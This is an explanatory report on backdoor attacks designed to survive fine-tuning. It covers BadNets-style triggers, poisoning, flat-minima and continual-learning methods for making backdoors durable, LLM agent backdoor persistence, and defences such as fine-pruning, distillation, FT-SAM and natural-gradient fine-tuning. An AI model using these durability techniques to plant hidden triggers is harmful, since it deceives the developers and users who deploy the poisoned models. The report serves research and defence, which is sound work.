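# Backdoor attacks built to survive fine-tuning: continual learning and flat minima

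## Backdoors, fine-tuning and what each side controls

A backdoor attack gives a neural network a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. The network works normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. Many users fine-tune a downloaded network, which means training it further on their own data, and if those data are clean (free of the trigger), the backdoor often fades. Researchers who take the attacker's side have therefore looked for backdoors that survive fine-tuning. Some simulate clean fine-tuning before they release the model. Some also steer the model towards a flat region, where small changes to its weights barely affect what it has learned.

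### How a network learns

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers in it, its parameters or weights, which together go by the symbol $\theta$. An image classifier takes in pixel values and returns a probability for each class, and the class with the highest probability is its answer. The loss is a single number for how far those answers are from the correct labels. For $N$ training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ it is usually an average:

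$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network and $\ell$ is the penalty for one image. Training is a search for parameters that make $L$ small.

Gradient descent does the searching. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. Each step moves all the parameters a little in the opposite direction:

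$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla L(\theta)$$

In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples instead of the whole dataset. The factor $\alpha$ is the learning rate. If the slope for one parameter is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the step lowers that parameter by 0.02. A higher rate generally moves the network further from its starting point in the same number of steps, but it may worsen the network's performance on tasks it already does well.

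Fine-tuning is this same procedure, started from already trained parameters. The gradient at each step depends on the examples in the batch and the network's current parameters. Clean images don't directly train the network to keep or remove a backdoor, so whatever happens to the backdoor during clean fine-tuning is a side effect. This effect can differ between two backdoored networks fine-tuned on the same images, because they start from different parameters.

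### The running example: BadNets

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) was the first well-known demonstration of a backdoor in a deep network. One of its networks classified handwritten digits, and the trigger was a single bright pixel in the corner of the image. Another, for American traffic signs, misclassified stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a sticker on them. When the researchers photographed a real stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note on it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

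The name BadNets now also refers to the simplest attack of this type. *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (Pham, Ta and colleagues, 2024) uses a version that will be our example from here on. The trigger is a randomly coloured square, 3 pixels by 3, in the bottom right corner, and the attacker wants the model to classify every image that carries it as class 0. One of the paper's datasets is CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, where class 0 is aeroplanes. Its images are 32 by 32 pixels, so the square covers 9 of the 1,024 pixels.

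To make a poisoned example, the attacker takes a training image, say a frog with the label "frog", pastes the square into the corner and changes the label to "aeroplane". Pham and colleagues poison 10% of the training data in their main experiments. Conventional backdoor training then consists of one round of ordinary training on clean and poisoned examples mixed together. If $T(x)$ stands for the image $x$ with the square added, the attacker wants

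$$f_\theta(x) = y \quad\text{and}\quad f_\theta(T(x)) = 0$$

The two demands hardly conflict. Images of frogs, ships and trucks with the square on them have nothing else in common that would predict "aeroplane", so the network lowers its loss by learning to detect the square. Gu and colleagues found that their digit networks had developed filters in the first layer that responded to the trigger, and that their traffic-sign network had three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer (the last layer that picks out visual features) that became active only when the trigger was present.

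### Two numbers, and why neither will do alone

Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker chose. For example, a tester might have 100 images, ten from each class. The tester first runs all of them unaltered, then pastes the square onto the 90 that are not aeroplanes and runs those again. The second count excludes the ten aeroplanes because a model that calls them aeroplanes is right. The figures below are invented for illustration.

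| Model | Clean images correct (of 100) | Triggered images called "aeroplane" (of 90) | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 92 | 1 | 92% | 1% |
| Backdoored | 92 | 90 | 92% | 100% |
| Broken: always answers "aeroplane" | 10 | 90 | 10% | 100% |
| Backdoored, then retrained too harshly | 45 | 3 | 45% | 3% |

Clean accuracy cannot distinguish a clean model from a backdoored one. Judged by attack success rate (ASR) alone, an unusable broken model would count as a perfect attack, and harsh retraining would count as a good defence even if it ruined the model. An attacker wants both measures to be high, while a defender wants high clean accuracy and an ASR near zero. The rest of this report concerns durability, which is how much of the ASR remains after later training on clean data.

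Real backdoors come close to the second row. In the single-target attacks that Gu and colleagues ran on digit images, the backdoored network's error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a network without a backdoor, and it gave the attacker's label to at least 99.91% of triggered images. A user who checks such a network on held-out clean images will accept it.

The measures need a small adjustment for language models, because a model that writes text or issues commands has no fixed list of classes. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) still use ASR for the probability that a triggered input produces the attacker's target behaviour. They add a false-triggering rate, which is the probability of the same behaviour without the trigger, and measure usefulness separately as the share of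 benchmark tasks the model completes. The broken classifier in the table would have a false-triggering rate of 100%.

### Three positions for an attacker

How much an attacker can do about durability depends on where in the making of the model the attacker sits.

A data poisoner, who can slip examples into a dataset that someone else will train on, is in the weakest position. The poisoner does not choose the optimiser, the learning rate or the order of the examples, and usually influences only a small part of the data. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) names poisoned public datasets and backdoored pretrained models as the two commonly exploited routes into language models.

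Gu and colleagues describe a user who sends a network design and a dataset to an outside company and gets trained parameters back. The user accepts the network if its accuracy on a private validation set reaches some threshold. As long as the network meets that threshold, a malicious trainer can do almost anything, including adding poisoned data, changing the learning rate or batch size, and setting parameters by hand. The trainer cannot change the network design and never sees the validation images.

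A supplier of finished weights publishes a model for others to download. The supplier may have trained it from scratch or altered someone else's clean model, and in either case can modify the parameters directly before release. Gu and colleagues also tested this setting, with a hypothetical user who downloads the American traffic-sign network and retrains its final layers to classify Swedish signs. The resulting network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly and 61.6% of triggered ones. When they multiplied the input weights of the trigger-detecting neurons by 20 before release, accuracy fell to 45.1% on triggered signs and 68.3% on clean signs. This was an early attempt to strengthen a backdoor against later training, but it was a mild test because the user did not retrain the convolutional layers, which contained the trigger-detecting neurons.

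The attacks designed for durability mostly combine the last two positions. Pham and colleagues assume an attacker who fully controls the trigger, the poisoned data and the training schedule, and then hands the model to the victim. Their method needs this control because it trains in two stages, one of them with a special optimiser, and an attacker who could only poison the data could arrange neither. Zhan and colleagues' attacker also prepares the weights before release, and knows what kind of task the developer has in mind and what software will surround the model, but has no access to the developer's training data.

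The attacker loses control of training once the developer receives the model. The developer then chooses the fine-tuning data, the learning rate and the number of steps, and the attacker can only try to get the trigger into the deployed model's input. An attacker who wants the backdoor to survive fine-tuning therefore has to prepare for a training run without knowing its details.

### The defender

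The defender in this literature has a downloaded model and a small set of clean examples, but does not know the trigger or whether the model has a backdoor at all. The defender wants to remove any backdoor while keeping the model accurate. Pham and colleagues set aside 5% of each training set for the defender, which is 2,500 images for CIFAR-10.

Researchers can measure ASR because they have the trigger. A real defender doesn't have it, and during fine-tuning can watch only clean accuracy, which looks much the same whether or not the backdoor is going away. So when an experiment shows that a fine-tuning recipe cuts ASR to 2%, a user who follows the recipe on a suspect model is trusting that the result carries over.

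Pham and colleagues also give the attacker an advantage by drawing the attacker's and defender's clean images from the same collection. This makes the attacker's simulated fine-tuning resemble the defender's actual fine-tuning more closely than an attacker could normally expect. Zhan and colleagues use a harder test, in which the two sides train on separate tasks.

Some other defences try to detect a poisoned model, while others prune suspicious neurons or train a fresh network to imitate the old one. Pham and colleagues argue that these tend to reduce accuracy or to work only on some network designs. Fine-tuning is attractive in practice because users do it anyway. People who download a general model nearly always want it for a particular job, so they train it further on their own data. If that step also removed backdoors, users would be protected with almost no extra effort. A fine-tuning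 defence does this deliberately, training a suspect model further on clean data with settings chosen to remove a backdoor and keep the accuracy.

### Who builds on other people's weights

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, is a well-documented case. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor's engineers compared candidate base models on coding knowledge, ability to track the state of a program, accuracy in predicting Cursor's own code, and efficiency. They chose Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) with 1.04 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They continued its pretraining on a large body of mostly code, ended that stage with a short round of supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks, and then applied large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts programming tasks and is rewarded for good solutions.

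Cursor was in the defender's position because it started with someone else's weights and then did its own training. None of this is evidence that Kimi K2.5 contains a backdoor. The selection tests that Cursor lists measure ordinary competence, which a well-made backdoor leaves intact. However, Cursor's later training was vastly larger than a pass over 2,500 images, so results from small fine-tuning sets may not transfer to it.

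Airbnb's approach is closer to the textbook set-up. *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, by Gibson and Elmalaha, describes an internal system that the company's engineers use to fine-tune small open-weight models into classifiers. One classifier, with 2 billion effective parameters, checks content against Airbnb's price transparency rules before publication, thousands of times a minute. A backdoor in a classifier like this would let forbidden content through when it contained a particular pattern.

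The practice has become a political matter in the United States. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint investigation of Chinese open-weight models in American products, drawing on briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Cursor's parent firm Anysphere. The committees warn that developers can download a model, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing where it came from. The original laboratory could add a backdoor, but so could anyone along that chain who alters the weights and passes them on. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models, citing geopolitical risk.

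### Continual learning

Clean fine-tuning can remove a backdoor because of catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose an earlier ability when it trains on something else. Researchers in continual learning try to limit this forgetting when a network trains on a sequence of tasks. Pham and colleagues sort their methods into three families. Regularisation methods add a penalty to the loss when parameters that mattered for an old task move away from their old values. Replay methods store some examples from old tasks and mix them into the new training data. Architecture-based methods give each task its own parameters and enlarge the network if it runs out. With all three, a network that preserves the old task too strongly learns the new one badly. Pham and colleagues apply this scheme to backdoors by treating the backdoor as the old task and the victim's clean fine-tuning as the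 new one. The defender relies on forgetting, which the attacker can try to prevent with techniques that other researchers developed for benign purposes.

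## Why clean fine-tuning often makes a model forget a backdoor

Clean images don't contain the coloured square, so fine-tuning on them never directly corrects a backdoored network for answering "aeroplane" when the square is present. Yet it cuts the ASR of some backdoors to almost nothing, while barely affecting others.

The usual explanation is catastrophic forgetting through shared parameters. Clean training adjusts those parameters to suit clean images, and without triggered images in the training data to preserve the backdoor, they can drift to values at which it fails. Suppose that in a triggered image of a frog, the square adds 8 points to the "aeroplane" score and the frog's own features add 6 to the "frog" score (invented numbers). Fine-tuning strengthens the frog features, raising their contribution to 7. It also alters some early filters that respond both to frogs and to the edges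 of the square, lowering the square's contribution to 6.5. The network now classifies the image as a frog but still detects the square, which is one reason some apparently removed backdoors are easy to restore.

The effect of a single step is easy to write down. Let $L_c$ be the loss on clean images and $L_b$ the loss on triggered images with the attacker's label. A clean training step with learning rate $\alpha$ changes the backdoor loss by approximately

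$$\Delta L_b \approx -\alpha\, \nabla L_c \cdot \nabla L_b$$

The dot product multiplies the two slopes for each parameter and adds up the results, so only parameters that affect both losses contribute. If the sum is negative, the clean step damages the backdoor. If it is zero, the two gradients are orthogonal (at right angles) and, to this approximation, the step does not affect the backdoor.

### Nearly orthogonal tasks

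Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, treated clean classification and the backdoor as two tasks in continual learning, because networks learn them at very different speeds. In ordinary training on mixed CIFAR-10 data, the BadNets backdoor reached an ASR of 100% within 10 epochs (passes through the data), when clean accuracy was still 71%. They measured the angle between the average gradient on a batch of 1,024 clean images and the average gradient on a batch of triggered ones.

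After 100 epochs the angle was 79° for BadNets, 73° for Blended, which mixes a faint pattern into the whole image, and 65° for WaNet, which warps the image slightly. It was only 43° for the composite attack, whose trigger is a combination of ordinary image features. Zhang and colleagues count about 70° as orthogonal for networks of this complexity. That is a loose standard, since two random directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost exactly 90° apart. All four angles are below 90°, so the dot products are positive and a small fine-tuning step on clean data should slightly lower the backdoor loss. Judging by the slopes alone, the backdoor should survive.

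Exact orthogonality would make it permanent. Write $\theta_b$ for the parameters once the network has learned the backdoor, $\theta_c$ for the parameters after further clean training, and $x_b$ for a triggered image. If the network is approximately linear in its parameters over that distance, then

$$f(x_b, \theta_c) \approx f(x_b, \theta_b) + \nabla_\theta f(x_b, \theta_b)\cdot(\theta_c - \theta_b)$$

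When the movement $\theta_c - \theta_b$ is orthogonal to the gradient for every triggered image, the last term is zero and the network's output on those images does not change. Zhang and colleagues came close to this in practice. They trained a network on BadNets-poisoned data for 10 epochs and then on clean data alone for 100, and the ASR was still 100%.

They also derived a bound for the case where the tasks overlap. If $r_b$ is the backdoor loss before clean training and $\tilde r_b$ the loss after it, then

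$$\tilde r_b \le 2r_b + C\,\lVert \phi(X_c)^\top \phi(X_b) \rVert_F^2$$

Here $\phi(X_c)$ and $\phi(X_b)$ contain the network's gradients on clean and triggered images, the squared norm measures how much they overlap, and $C$ collects terms that the derivation treats as constant. A small overlap therefore guarantees that a well-learned backdoor survives. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that a large overlap means the backdoor fades, but this doesn't follow from an upper bound, which only shows that a large overlap permits forgetting.

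Forgetting therefore requires some departure from exact orthogonality. Shared parameters provide one, and random batches may provide another, because gradients that are orthogonal on average need not be orthogonal in each batch. A third possibility is weight decay, a common training option that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Clean training rebuilds the weights needed for clean images but not those used only for the trigger.

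Curvature supplies a more general answer. Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, assume that the attacker has trained the network to a minimum of the backdoor loss. The gradient $\nabla L_b$ is then zero, so the first-order effect vanishes whichever way clean training moves. What remains, for a movement $d$ in the parameters, is

$$L_b(\theta + d) - L_b(\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top H d$$

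where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the backdoor loss curves in each direction. At a minimum this quantity cannot be negative. Clean data therefore need not oppose the backdoor at all. It is enough that they move the network some distance in a direction where the backdoor loss curves upwards, and doubling the distance quadruples the damage. The formula is a local approximation, but it accounts for both outcomes in the opening puzzle, because clean training may move the network a long way or hardly at all.

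A defender can also try to create the missing overlap. Research on continual learning has found that a new task causes more forgetting when it is more closely aligned with the old one. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) build on this finding in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*. They conclude that a task meant to erase a backdoor should be aligned with the backdoor and orthogonal to clean classification. Ordinary clean fine-tuning is not designed to meet either condition.

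### Pruning the neurons that clean images leave idle

Orthogonality can arise in many image networks because they use ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their input is negative. If a neuron responds to the trigger but outputs zero on every clean image, the clean gradient is zero for the weights leading into and out of it, so clean fine-tuning without weight decay cannot change them. Gu and colleagues found trigger-only neurons in BadNets, which suggests deleting such neurons as an alternative defence.

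In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) pruned three backdoored networks: a face recogniser triggered by a pair of sunglasses, a spoken-digit recogniser triggered by a noise pattern, and a traffic-sign detector triggered by a Post-it note. They ran clean inputs through each network, recorded the average activity of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, and deleted neurons starting with the least active. The first deletions had no effect because those neurons responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs. After 68% to 82% of the neurons had been deleted, the ASR dropped sharply while clean accuracy barely changed. By stopping once clean accuracy had fallen by more than 4%, they cut the ASR from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

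They then designed an attack against their own pruning defence by training the network so that clean and triggered inputs activated the same neurons. Pruning could no longer separate the two, but the backdoor now depended on neurons that clean fine-tuning does change. Fine-pruning therefore prunes first and then fine-tunes. In the best cases, it reduced the attack success rate to 0% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.4%.

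Later tests of fine-pruning gave very different results. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, it left an ASR of 1.5% in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, 57% in Wei and colleagues', and 99.7% in *Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021). Li, Lyu and colleagues suspect that their network was too small for the method. Its last convolutional layer had few neurons, and most of them probably served both the clean task and the backdoor, so few could be pruned safely.

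### Distillation and paths between models

Li and colleagues proposed a defence that uses fine-tuning twice. The defender first fine-tunes a copy of the suspect network on clean images. This copy is the teacher, and the original backdoored network is the student. The defender then fine-tunes the student on the same images with an extra penalty that pulls its intermediate layers towards the teacher's. For each layer $l$ they compute an attention map $A^l$, a heat map of where in the image the layer responds most strongly, by summing the squared activity of all its filters at each position. The loss is

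$$L = L_c + \beta \sum_l \left\lVert \frac{A_T^l}{\lVert A_T^l \rVert} - \frac{A_S^l}{\lVert A_S^l \rVert} \right\rVert$$

with $T$ for the teacher, $S$ for the student and $\beta$ for the weight of the penalty.

With 5% of the clean training data, neural attention distillation (NAD) reduced the average ASR of six attacks from 99% to 7%, while plain fine-tuning reduced it to 37%. Clean accuracy fell from 83.5% to about 81% with either method. Surprisingly, the NAD student ended up cleaner than its teacher, which was only partly clean. This is probably because the penalty acts directly on the middle layers, which the classification loss changes little once the network labels clean images correctly. Weight decay contributed little, since it shrank the weights by less than 1% over the roughly 400 training steps.

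Li and colleagues also suggest that plain fine-tuning did as well as it did because the clean data may have contained patterns resembling a trigger. As is common practice, they randomly shifted the training images, which left black edges, and blanked out small squares. The altered images kept their correct labels, so a black patch on a frog labelled "frog" would have trained the model directly against a patch-shaped trigger. They did not isolate this effect, but it could make fine-tuning look stronger against BadNets than against triggers that don't resemble any common alteration.

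Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, repaired networks by a different route. Two separately trained networks of the same design usually have quite different parameters, $w_1$ and $w_2$, but researchers had found that a simple curve of equally good networks often connects them. Zhao and colleagues used the curve

$$\phi(t) = (1-t)^2 w_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\theta + t^2 w_2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

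and trained only the middle point $\theta$, so that networks all along the curve had a low loss on clean images. Both ends were backdoored. A defender with a single suspect network can fine-tune it and use the result as the other end.

On CIFAR-10, with 2,500 clean images, the network a tenth of the way along the curve had a clean accuracy of 88% and an ASR of 1.1%. Plain fine-tuning gave 84% and 1.5%. The difference in ASR was far larger on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. With 250 clean images, both methods kept 89% accuracy, but the ASR was 63% after fine-tuning and 4.3% for the network from the curve. Networks that classify clean images well and lack the backdoor evidently exist quite close to the backdoored one, and plain fine-tuning may stop before it reaches them.

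Moving the weights far from their backdoored values is not enough to remove a backdoor, however. When Zhao and colleagues added random noise to the weights of a backdoored CIFAR-10 network, clean accuracy fell to 21% while the attack success rate stayed at 97%. A useful defence has to change the weights in directions that damage the backdoor more than the clean task.

Zhang and colleagues later compared fine-pruning and NAD across many attacks, and expected both to work best against highly orthogonal backdoors. This seems to contradict their theorem, but these defences do more than train on clean data. Pruning, for instance, works better when the backdoor has its own neurons. They also scored linearity, which is how closely the neurons most active on triggered images behave like a linear function when noise perturbs their input, with 1 being a perfect fit. BadNets scored 0.99, and both defences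 cut its ASR on CIFAR-10 below 2%. The composite attack scored 0.68 and kept an ASR above 90% against both. The pattern has clear exceptions. Lira, an attack that adds nearly invisible noise, had an angle of 73° and a perfect linearity score, yet it kept an ASR of 60% after fine-pruning and 100% after NAD. WaNet scored lower than Lira on both measures, but its ASR fell below 2%.

### The learning-rate dilemma

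To study how far fine-tuning moves a network's weights, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned networks with four different backdoors on all the available clean data. They then measured the loss along a straight line through parameter space from each original network to its fine-tuned version and beyond. Clean loss fell on the way to the fine-tuned network, but backdoor loss was still low there for every attack except BadNets. Further along the line, up to twice the original distance, the ASR dropped substantially with little harm to clean accuracy. Their defence therefore rewards distance from the starting weights. The survey *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) reports a similar finding from the work on FT-SAM, a defence based on flatness, in which ordinary fine-tuning barely changed the size of the weights.

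A network that already fits its clean images has a small gradient on them, so small steps hardly change it. A higher learning rate is the obvious remedy. Sha, He and colleagues (2022) tested several rates in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*. After 100 epochs at 0.0001, the attack success rate was still high, while at 0.001 the backdoors faded gradually over those epochs. At 0.1 they disappeared within one epoch, but clean accuracy suffered because large steps also disturb parameters that the clean task needs. A defender with few clean images may be unable to repair that damage. Zhao and colleagues got only 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they trained a network from scratch on 2,500 images.

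Sha and colleagues' method, super-fine-tuning, alternates between high and low learning rates. For about ten epochs, the learning rate repeatedly rises from 0.0003 to 0.1 and falls back; after that, it rises only to a much lower peak. The high rates make the model forget the backdoor, and the low rates restore accuracy. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the ASR of the Blended attack from 99.8% to 8.1%, about what a clean network would score the way they measure it, with roughly 94% clean accuracy.

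The compromise depends on having enough data. With only a tenth of the clean training set, the same schedule left the Blended attack with an ASR of 95%. Raising the peak learning rate to 0.3 generally removed the backdoors that had survived, but clean accuracy for the Blended network fell from 91.9% to 88.1%. A real defender cannot tune this trade-off well because they cannot measure the ASR.

Which layers the user fine-tunes matters as much as the learning rate. Sha and colleagues tested a backdoored encoder, a network that turns images into features for other classifiers to use. The attack success rate was 99.8% when the user trained only a new classifier on top of the encoder, but it fell to 12.7% within one epoch when the user fine-tuned the encoder as well.

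### Backdoors that survive without preparation

Poisoning less data can also make a backdoor more durable, even if the attacker doesn't intend it. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) varied the poisoned share of CIFAR-10 from 20% down to 0.5%. Plain fine-tuning worked against BadNets and Blended when the share was 10% or more, but failed at 5% or less. With 1% of the data poisoned, BadNets still had an attack success rate of 99.8% after fine-tuning.

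Min and colleagues trace this to the features that the network computes just before its final layer. In two-dimensional plots of these features for Blended, triggered images formed their own cluster at a 10% poisoning rate but mixed with genuine images of the target class at 1%. This is plausible because CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so a 10% rate adds as many poisoned images as the target class has genuine ones, while a 1% rate adds only 500. Such plots distort distances, however, and an intervention gives better evidence. Min and colleagues replaced the final layer with random weights, froze it, and trained the rest of the network on clean images, which forced the features to change. For BadNets at 1%, the ASR fell to 3.2% and clean accuracy fell by three percentage points.

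Feature shift tuning (FST) achieves the same with less damage. It also starts from a random final layer, but trains it together with the rest of the network to minimise

$$L_c + \alpha\, \langle w, w^{\text{ori}} \rangle \quad \text{with } \lVert w \rVert \text{ held fixed}$$

where $w$ is the new final layer, $w^{\text{ori}}$ the original one, and $\alpha$ here sets the strength of the penalty. The inner product is large when the two layers point the same way, so the penalty drives them apart. The fixed norm stops the optimiser from lowering the penalty just by making $w$ enormous. Across 19 CIFAR-10 tests at poisoning rates of 5% or less, FST brought the average ASR from 88% to 0.5% in 10 epochs and lowered clean accuracy by one point.

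Zhang and colleagues did not find the same dependence on poisoning rate. The gradient angle they measured for a patch trigger stayed between 78° and 80° as the rate rose from 1% to 50%, and fine-pruning and NAD worked at every rate. They did not test plain fine-tuning in that comparison, so both results can be right. But the gradient angle evidently does not reflect whatever makes low-rate backdoors durable in Min and colleagues' tests.

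The figures below are for plain fine-tuning of CIFAR-10 networks whose attackers made no effort to resist it.

| Test | Share of data poisoned | BadNets: ASR afterwards | Blended: ASR afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 2,500 clean images | 10% | 1.5% | not tested |
| Li and colleagues | as in the original attacks | 17.2% | 36.6% |
| Sha and colleagues, 100 epochs | 10% | no figure given | 97.8% |
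| Wei and colleagues | 10% | 1.5% | 96.1% |
| Min and colleagues | 1% | 99.8% | 82.4% |

Blended survived in most of these tests, even at a 10% poisoning rate. Min and colleagues removed it at that poisoning rate with learning rates of 0.01 to 0.03, whereas Sha and colleagues kept the low learning rate of the original training. Differences in fine-tuning settings could also explain why BadNets lasted through 100 epochs of clean fine-tuning in Zhang and colleagues' experiment but disappeared in others.

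The running example, BadNets at the conventional 10% poisoning rate, is therefore one of the easiest backdoors to remove by fine-tuning. An attack that outlasts it is less impressive than one that outlasts Blended or BadNets at a 1% poisoning rate.

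## Flatness, and why attackers and defenders both seek it

Clean fine-tuning moves a backdoored network's weights, and the damage to the backdoor depends on how sharply the backdoor loss curves in the direction of movement. Attackers who want a durable backdoor therefore look for flat regions, where this loss curves little. Several defences also push a suspect network into a flat region, and the papers proposing them report that this removes the backdoor. Both approaches can work because they flatten different losses.

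### Measuring flatness

The second-order estimate of damage to a backdoor applies to any smooth loss. At a minimum, a small movement $d$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac12 d^\top H d$, where $H$ is the Hessian of that loss. The eigenvectors of $H$ are perpendicular directions in parameter space, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the curvature along one of them. If $d_i$ is the part of the movement along direction $i$, then

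$$L(\theta + d) - L(\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i d_i^2 \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_{\max}\lVert d\rVert^2$$

A minimum is flat if this rise is small for a movement of a given length. The usual measure is the largest eigenvalue of $H$, $\lambda_{\max}$, which gives the curvature in the direction where it is greatest. The trace of $H$, the sum of all its eigenvalues, gives the total curvature.

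Along a single direction the loss is $\tfrac12\lambda d^2$. A move of $d = 0.3$ raises the loss by 0.45 in a sharp direction with $\lambda = 10$, but by only 0.0045 in a flat one with $\lambda = 0.1$. In the flat direction the weights can move 3 units, ten times as far, before the loss rises by 0.45. Most classifiers use a loss equal to minus the logarithm of the probability they assign to the desired label. If the network initially classifies a triggered image as "aeroplane" with near certainty, a rise of 0.45 lowers that probability to 64%, and a rise of 0.0045 lowers it to 99.6%. The network still classifies the image as "aeroplane" in both cases, so the backdoor loss can rise a good deal before the ASR falls.

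### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for flat regions by minimising the highest loss within a distance $\rho$ of the current parameters:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert \le \rho} L(\theta + \epsilon)$$

Finding the exact worst point would be expensive. SAM instead treats the loss as a straight slope over this short distance, so that the worst point lies directly uphill. Each training step then has two parts:

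$$\epsilon = \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla L(\theta)\rVert}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\nabla L(\theta + \epsilon)$$

The optimiser moves uphill by $\rho$, computes the gradient there, returns to where it started and takes an ordinary step using the uphill gradient. This requires two gradient calculations per step instead of one.

Suppose two minima both have an ordinary loss of zero, with curvatures of 10 and 0.1. With $\rho = 0.3$, SAM's objective is 0.45 at the sharp minimum and 0.0045 at the flat one. The objective would still be lower at the flat minimum if the ordinary loss there were 0.1.

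SAM also keeps the weights moving when ordinary training has nearly stopped. At a distance of 0.01 from the sharp minimum, the ordinary gradient is $10 \times 0.01 = 0.1$. SAM computes its gradient at a distance of 0.31, where it is 3.1, so its step is 31 times as large. Larger steps help a fine-tuning defence overcome the small gradients on clean images.

### Defences that smooth the clean loss

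In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) propose FT-SAM, a defence that fine-tunes with SAM instead of the ordinary optimiser. They first applied ordinary fine-tuning to a CIFAR-10 network with the Blended backdoor, using 2,500 clean images for 100 epochs, and the ASR fell only from 97.7% to 82.2%. To find the neurons that carried the backdoor, they measured how much each neuron's activity changed when they added the trigger to an image. The neurons that reacted most tended to have large weights, but their gradients on clean images were as small as those of other neurons, so fine-tuning barely changed those weights.

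FT-SAM therefore allows larger weights to move further in the uphill step:

$$\epsilon = \rho\,\frac{T^2\,\nabla L(\theta)}{\lVert T\,\nabla L(\theta)\rVert}, \qquad T = \mathrm{diag}\big(|\theta_1|, \ldots, |\theta_n|\big)$$

If $T$ is the identity matrix, this is plain SAM, which Zhu and colleagues found less effective, especially against complex attacks. FT-SAM shrank the weights overall and changed the neurons with the largest weights most. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, it reduced the average ASR from 95.7% to 2.5%, while plain fine-tuning reduced it to 38.8%. Clean accuracy was 92% with either method. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, FT-SAM reduced the ASR to 1.2% and plain fine-tuning reduced it to 41.8%, but FT-SAM lowered clean accuracy from 56.4% to 52.2%.

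Flatness may not explain these results. Zhu and colleagues base their explanation on the size of the weights. When they penalised large weights during fine-tuning, the backdoors weakened, but the right penalty varied widely between attacks. A penalty strong enough to remove a backdoor usually greatly reduced clean accuracy. SAM's larger steps could also explain the results, since Wei and colleagues found that moving further from the backdoored weights can remove backdoors that ordinary fine-tuning leaves in place.

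Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning*, make a claim about curvature itself. They argue that a backdoored network has to fit two kinds of data, clean and poisoned, and so ends up in a sharper minimum than an honest network. To test this, they computed the Hessian of the loss on clean training images. An honest CIFAR-10 network had a $\lambda_{\max}$ of about 20, while networks with four different backdoors had values between 564 and 716. They then fine-tuned the backdoored networks on about 500 clean images, with these results for BadNets:

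| Fine-tuning of the BadNets network | $\lambda_{\max}$ on clean data | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 573.8 | 100% | 93.0% |
| All layers, ordinary gradient descent | 4.4 | 4.9% | 85.9% |
| Last layer only, ordinary gradient descent | 556.1 | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Last layer only, natural gradient | 2.8 | 1.9% | 88.3% |

Their method, natural gradient fine-tuning (NGF), is the one in the last row. It replaces the ordinary update with

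$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\, F^{-1}\nabla L, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log p_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y\mid x)^\top\big]$$

where $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability the network gives to label $y$ for image $x$. The matrix $F$, called the Fisher information, describes how strongly the network's predictions respond to each change in the weights. Multiplying by its inverse lengthens the step in directions where clean predictions hardly change and shortens it where they change quickly. The calculation is feasible because the last layer of this network has only 5,120 weights. An extra penalty discourages changes to the weights that matter most for clean images.

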